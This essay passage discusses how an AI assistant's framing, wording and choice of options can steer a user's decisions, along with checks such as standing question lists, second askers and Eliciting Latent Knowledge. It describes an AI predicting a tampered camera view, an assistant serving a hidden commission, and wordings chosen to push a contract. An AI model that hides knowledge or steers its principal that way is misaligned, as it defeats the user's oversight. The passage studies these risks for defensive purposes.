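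The other options offered also affect how much the wording matters. *Changing Decisions* found that a decoy that worked against the frame made the framing effect smaller, while one that worked with a positive frame made it larger. Two wordings might therefore produce the same answer with one set of options and different answers with another. Decoys that worked with the frame also made people more confident, so an assistant cannot treat a user's confidence as evidence that the frame had no effect.

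### Questions the principal sets

A principal can limit the assistant's choice of subject and options by setting some of the questions:

- answer an open question before seeing any options
- fix the criteria before seeing any options
- make the assistant answer a standing list of questions about every decision
- ask what the assistant has left out.

An open question lets people give answers that a list would have left out, as many did in Schuman and Presser's survey about jobs. The assistant can still offer its own list afterwards, and the principal can compare it with their first answer.

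If people set their criteria before the assistant asks anything, the order of its questions can lose its influence. If the traveller in the hotel example had begun by asking for the highest guest score, the order of the assistant's questions would not have mattered. But people often learn what matters to them by looking at options. An assistant could let them change their criteria and keep a record of each change and what they had read just before it.

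Medicine already uses standing lists, such as the international standards for what patient decision aids should contain. These aids are leaflets and online tools that help people choose between treatments. The standards call for both survival and death rates, according to *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*. *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template* quotes a further rule that good and bad features should appear in equal detail, for example with similar fonts and statistics. Developers should also explain what will happen if the patient does nothing, and give the chances for each treatment over the same period.

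The last rule would help the manager as well. With 50 deliveries a year, a supplier that delivers late 2% of the time is as reliable as one with a 64% chance of at least one late delivery in a year, but the second sounds far worse. A firm that wrote its list before considering any particular supplier would also find it hard to slant the list towards one.

Someone still has to check that the answers follow the list. *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* scored five aids from 1 to 4 on each standard, and three got the lowest score on the standard for offering more than one way to view the probabilities. Balance is harder to check because, as *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* observes, guidelines require it but barely define it.

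The right to ask about omissions works best when the manager asks a specific question. An open question such as "What have you left out?" lets the assistant choose again what to mention. If she asks whether a supplier's workers have gone on strike, an assistant that has the record must tell her, lie or visibly avoid the question.

People still cannot ask about things they do not know exist, as with the manager and data storage. A standing list can help if a colleague has met the problem before and added it, but it cannot contain a risk that is new to the whole firm.

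### A second asker

A second AI or another person may know about an option the principal has never heard of. They could write the list of options, or argue for whatever the first assistant left out. This is most useful when the first assistant has an aim they do not share, such as earning a commission from one hotel.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could get an AI to report what it knows. In their example, an AI guarding a diamond can predict that a camera will show the diamond in place, even if someone has stolen it and tampered with the camera. One of their suggestions is to train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgment might be wrong.

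Christiano and colleagues would also train several different "reporters" to answer questions about what the AI knows, and treat a plan as problematic if any of them reported tampering. They argue that a lone alarm deserves attention because the other reporters may only be giving the answer a person would expect, but they acknowledge that this argument fails once training rewards a reporter for raising alarms. A company could apply the same rule to menus and show any option that at least one asker considers important. However, an asker rewarded for every omission it found would soon make the menu unreadable.

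A second asker also helps less if it tends to overlook the same things as the first. Suppose each overlooks an important drawback one time in five. Both will miss it 4% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 16% of the time if the second overlooks 80% of what the first does. Mistakes may well overlap between different companies' models, since the three in Rahman's experiment moved people's values in much the same direction. A colleague who has worked with the supplier might add more than another model would.

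### Choosing in advance whom to trust

The methods so far try to improve particular questions. Christiano and colleagues also outline a way for people to decide beforehand which influences they will accept. They present it as a rough proposal for guiding a powerful AI that answers factual questions honestly:

1. The AI predicts various people the principal could become by tomorrow, depending on what it does today.
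2. The principal asks about them, for example whether they are safe and have eaten, and picks the one whose judgment they would most trust. Two AIs could debate which is the better choice.
3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick in turn, and repeats this many times.
4. It then takes the action that it predicts the last person in the series would like best.

The principal can also pick somebody else who seems likely to decide more wisely. The person who judges a possible future must not be living in it, so that the AI gains nothing by making people there easy to please. Bob, who did not want to see conspiracy theories, could refuse to let the version of himself who had come to believe them make his decisions.

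Some influences would look harmless even in advance. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advert, designed by a brilliant marketer, that leads someone to devote their life to making paperclips five years after seeing it. The person could watch it and notice nothing wrong. But they had no reason to prefer this advert to the many others they could have watched. Nearly all the versions of them who saw something else would think making paperclips was a bad outcome, so the AI should give little weight to the one who disagrees.

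The same reasoning could apply to an assistant's questions. Suppose 100 wordings look equally fair to the manager, and the assistant predicts that 95 would lead her to sign a one-year contract and five a ten-year one. It should not use one of those five and then treat her answer as what she wants. This is like asking the question in several versions, except that her memory of earlier versions can't affect her answers, because the assistant predicts them. But she has to trust the predictions. If the wordings split 50 to 50, averaging over them doesn't help.

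The usual outcome can also be unsound. Christiano and colleagues point out that people might slowly go mad in most possible atmospheres, so an AI that averaged over atmospheres would conclude that madness was the right result of reflection. They would therefore make an exception for conditions close to those people are adapted to. They also say that the AI would have to work out what other agents might have done differently, and that this problem may remain unsolved.

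Wei Dai asked why the method would not filter out a friend's good argument along with the advert. Christiano accepted that it would filter out anything that greatly changed a person's values unless the person specifically wanted that influence. People could choose to hear their friend's arguments, but they could not use the method to find out whether the friend was helping or manipulating them.

Christiano later compared the idea to a list of approved influences. He acknowledged Wei Dai's frequent point that people's views develop through social life, where people also compete with one another. This may make it hard to separate the social influences people want from manipulation by rivals with AI advisers. Christiano found it somewhat frightening to rely on each year's self to judge the next, but thought it no worse than how people already live.

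A manager could write such a list without predicting anything about her future self. She might let her assistant mention prices, delivery times and legal risks, but not what her rivals have chosen. This would protect her from a kind of pressure she dislikes, though she would miss the occasional case in which a rival's choice was good evidence.

### Questioning a narrow question

Sometimes the principal's own question is too narrow. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, drafted by the research organisation Forethought in April 2026, recommends that an assistant point out alternatives when someone treats a decision as having only two options. If the stakes are high, the assistant should ask whether the person ought to decide so quickly, alone, or with so little information. Otherwise, it should answer the question it received. Forethought suggests testing a new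 frame by whether the user would thank the assistant for it, "either now or in hindsight".

The author gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini four scenarios and compared their answers with the advice he or she had hoped for. In one, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after its safety team finds worrying behaviour. The assistants mostly gave detailed strategic analysis and rarely questioned how the company was making the decision. They did somewhat better with a product manager who wanted to change careers. Forethought calls the conclusions very tentative, since the work took a couple of days and relied on one person's view of a good answer.

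An assistant that widens the frame still directs attention to whatever it adds. In another scenario, a senator's aide wants to know which of about a dozen health bills could pass and would be popular in the senator's home state. In the model answer, the assistant recommends some that fit, then says it will "flag separately" a bill on pandemic preparedness that does not. The assistant is open about this, and the advice may be good, but it has still singled out one bill.

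Forethought recognises that such remarks could seem preachy or covertly manipulative. It advises the assistant to be open about them, and to hold back if it expects the user to find them irrelevant or driven by an agenda. Holding back would make the assistant less annoying, but the remarks would then go to the people most likely to accept them. The hindsight test also has a familiar weakness, since the new frame may change how the user looks back.

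A developer could check for steering by giving the assistant the same decision many times and changing only which option the user favours. Suppose it questions the decision process of 60% of managers who want to switch suppliers, but only 20% of those who want to renew. Each challenge might be sensible, but the overall pattern would favour renewal.
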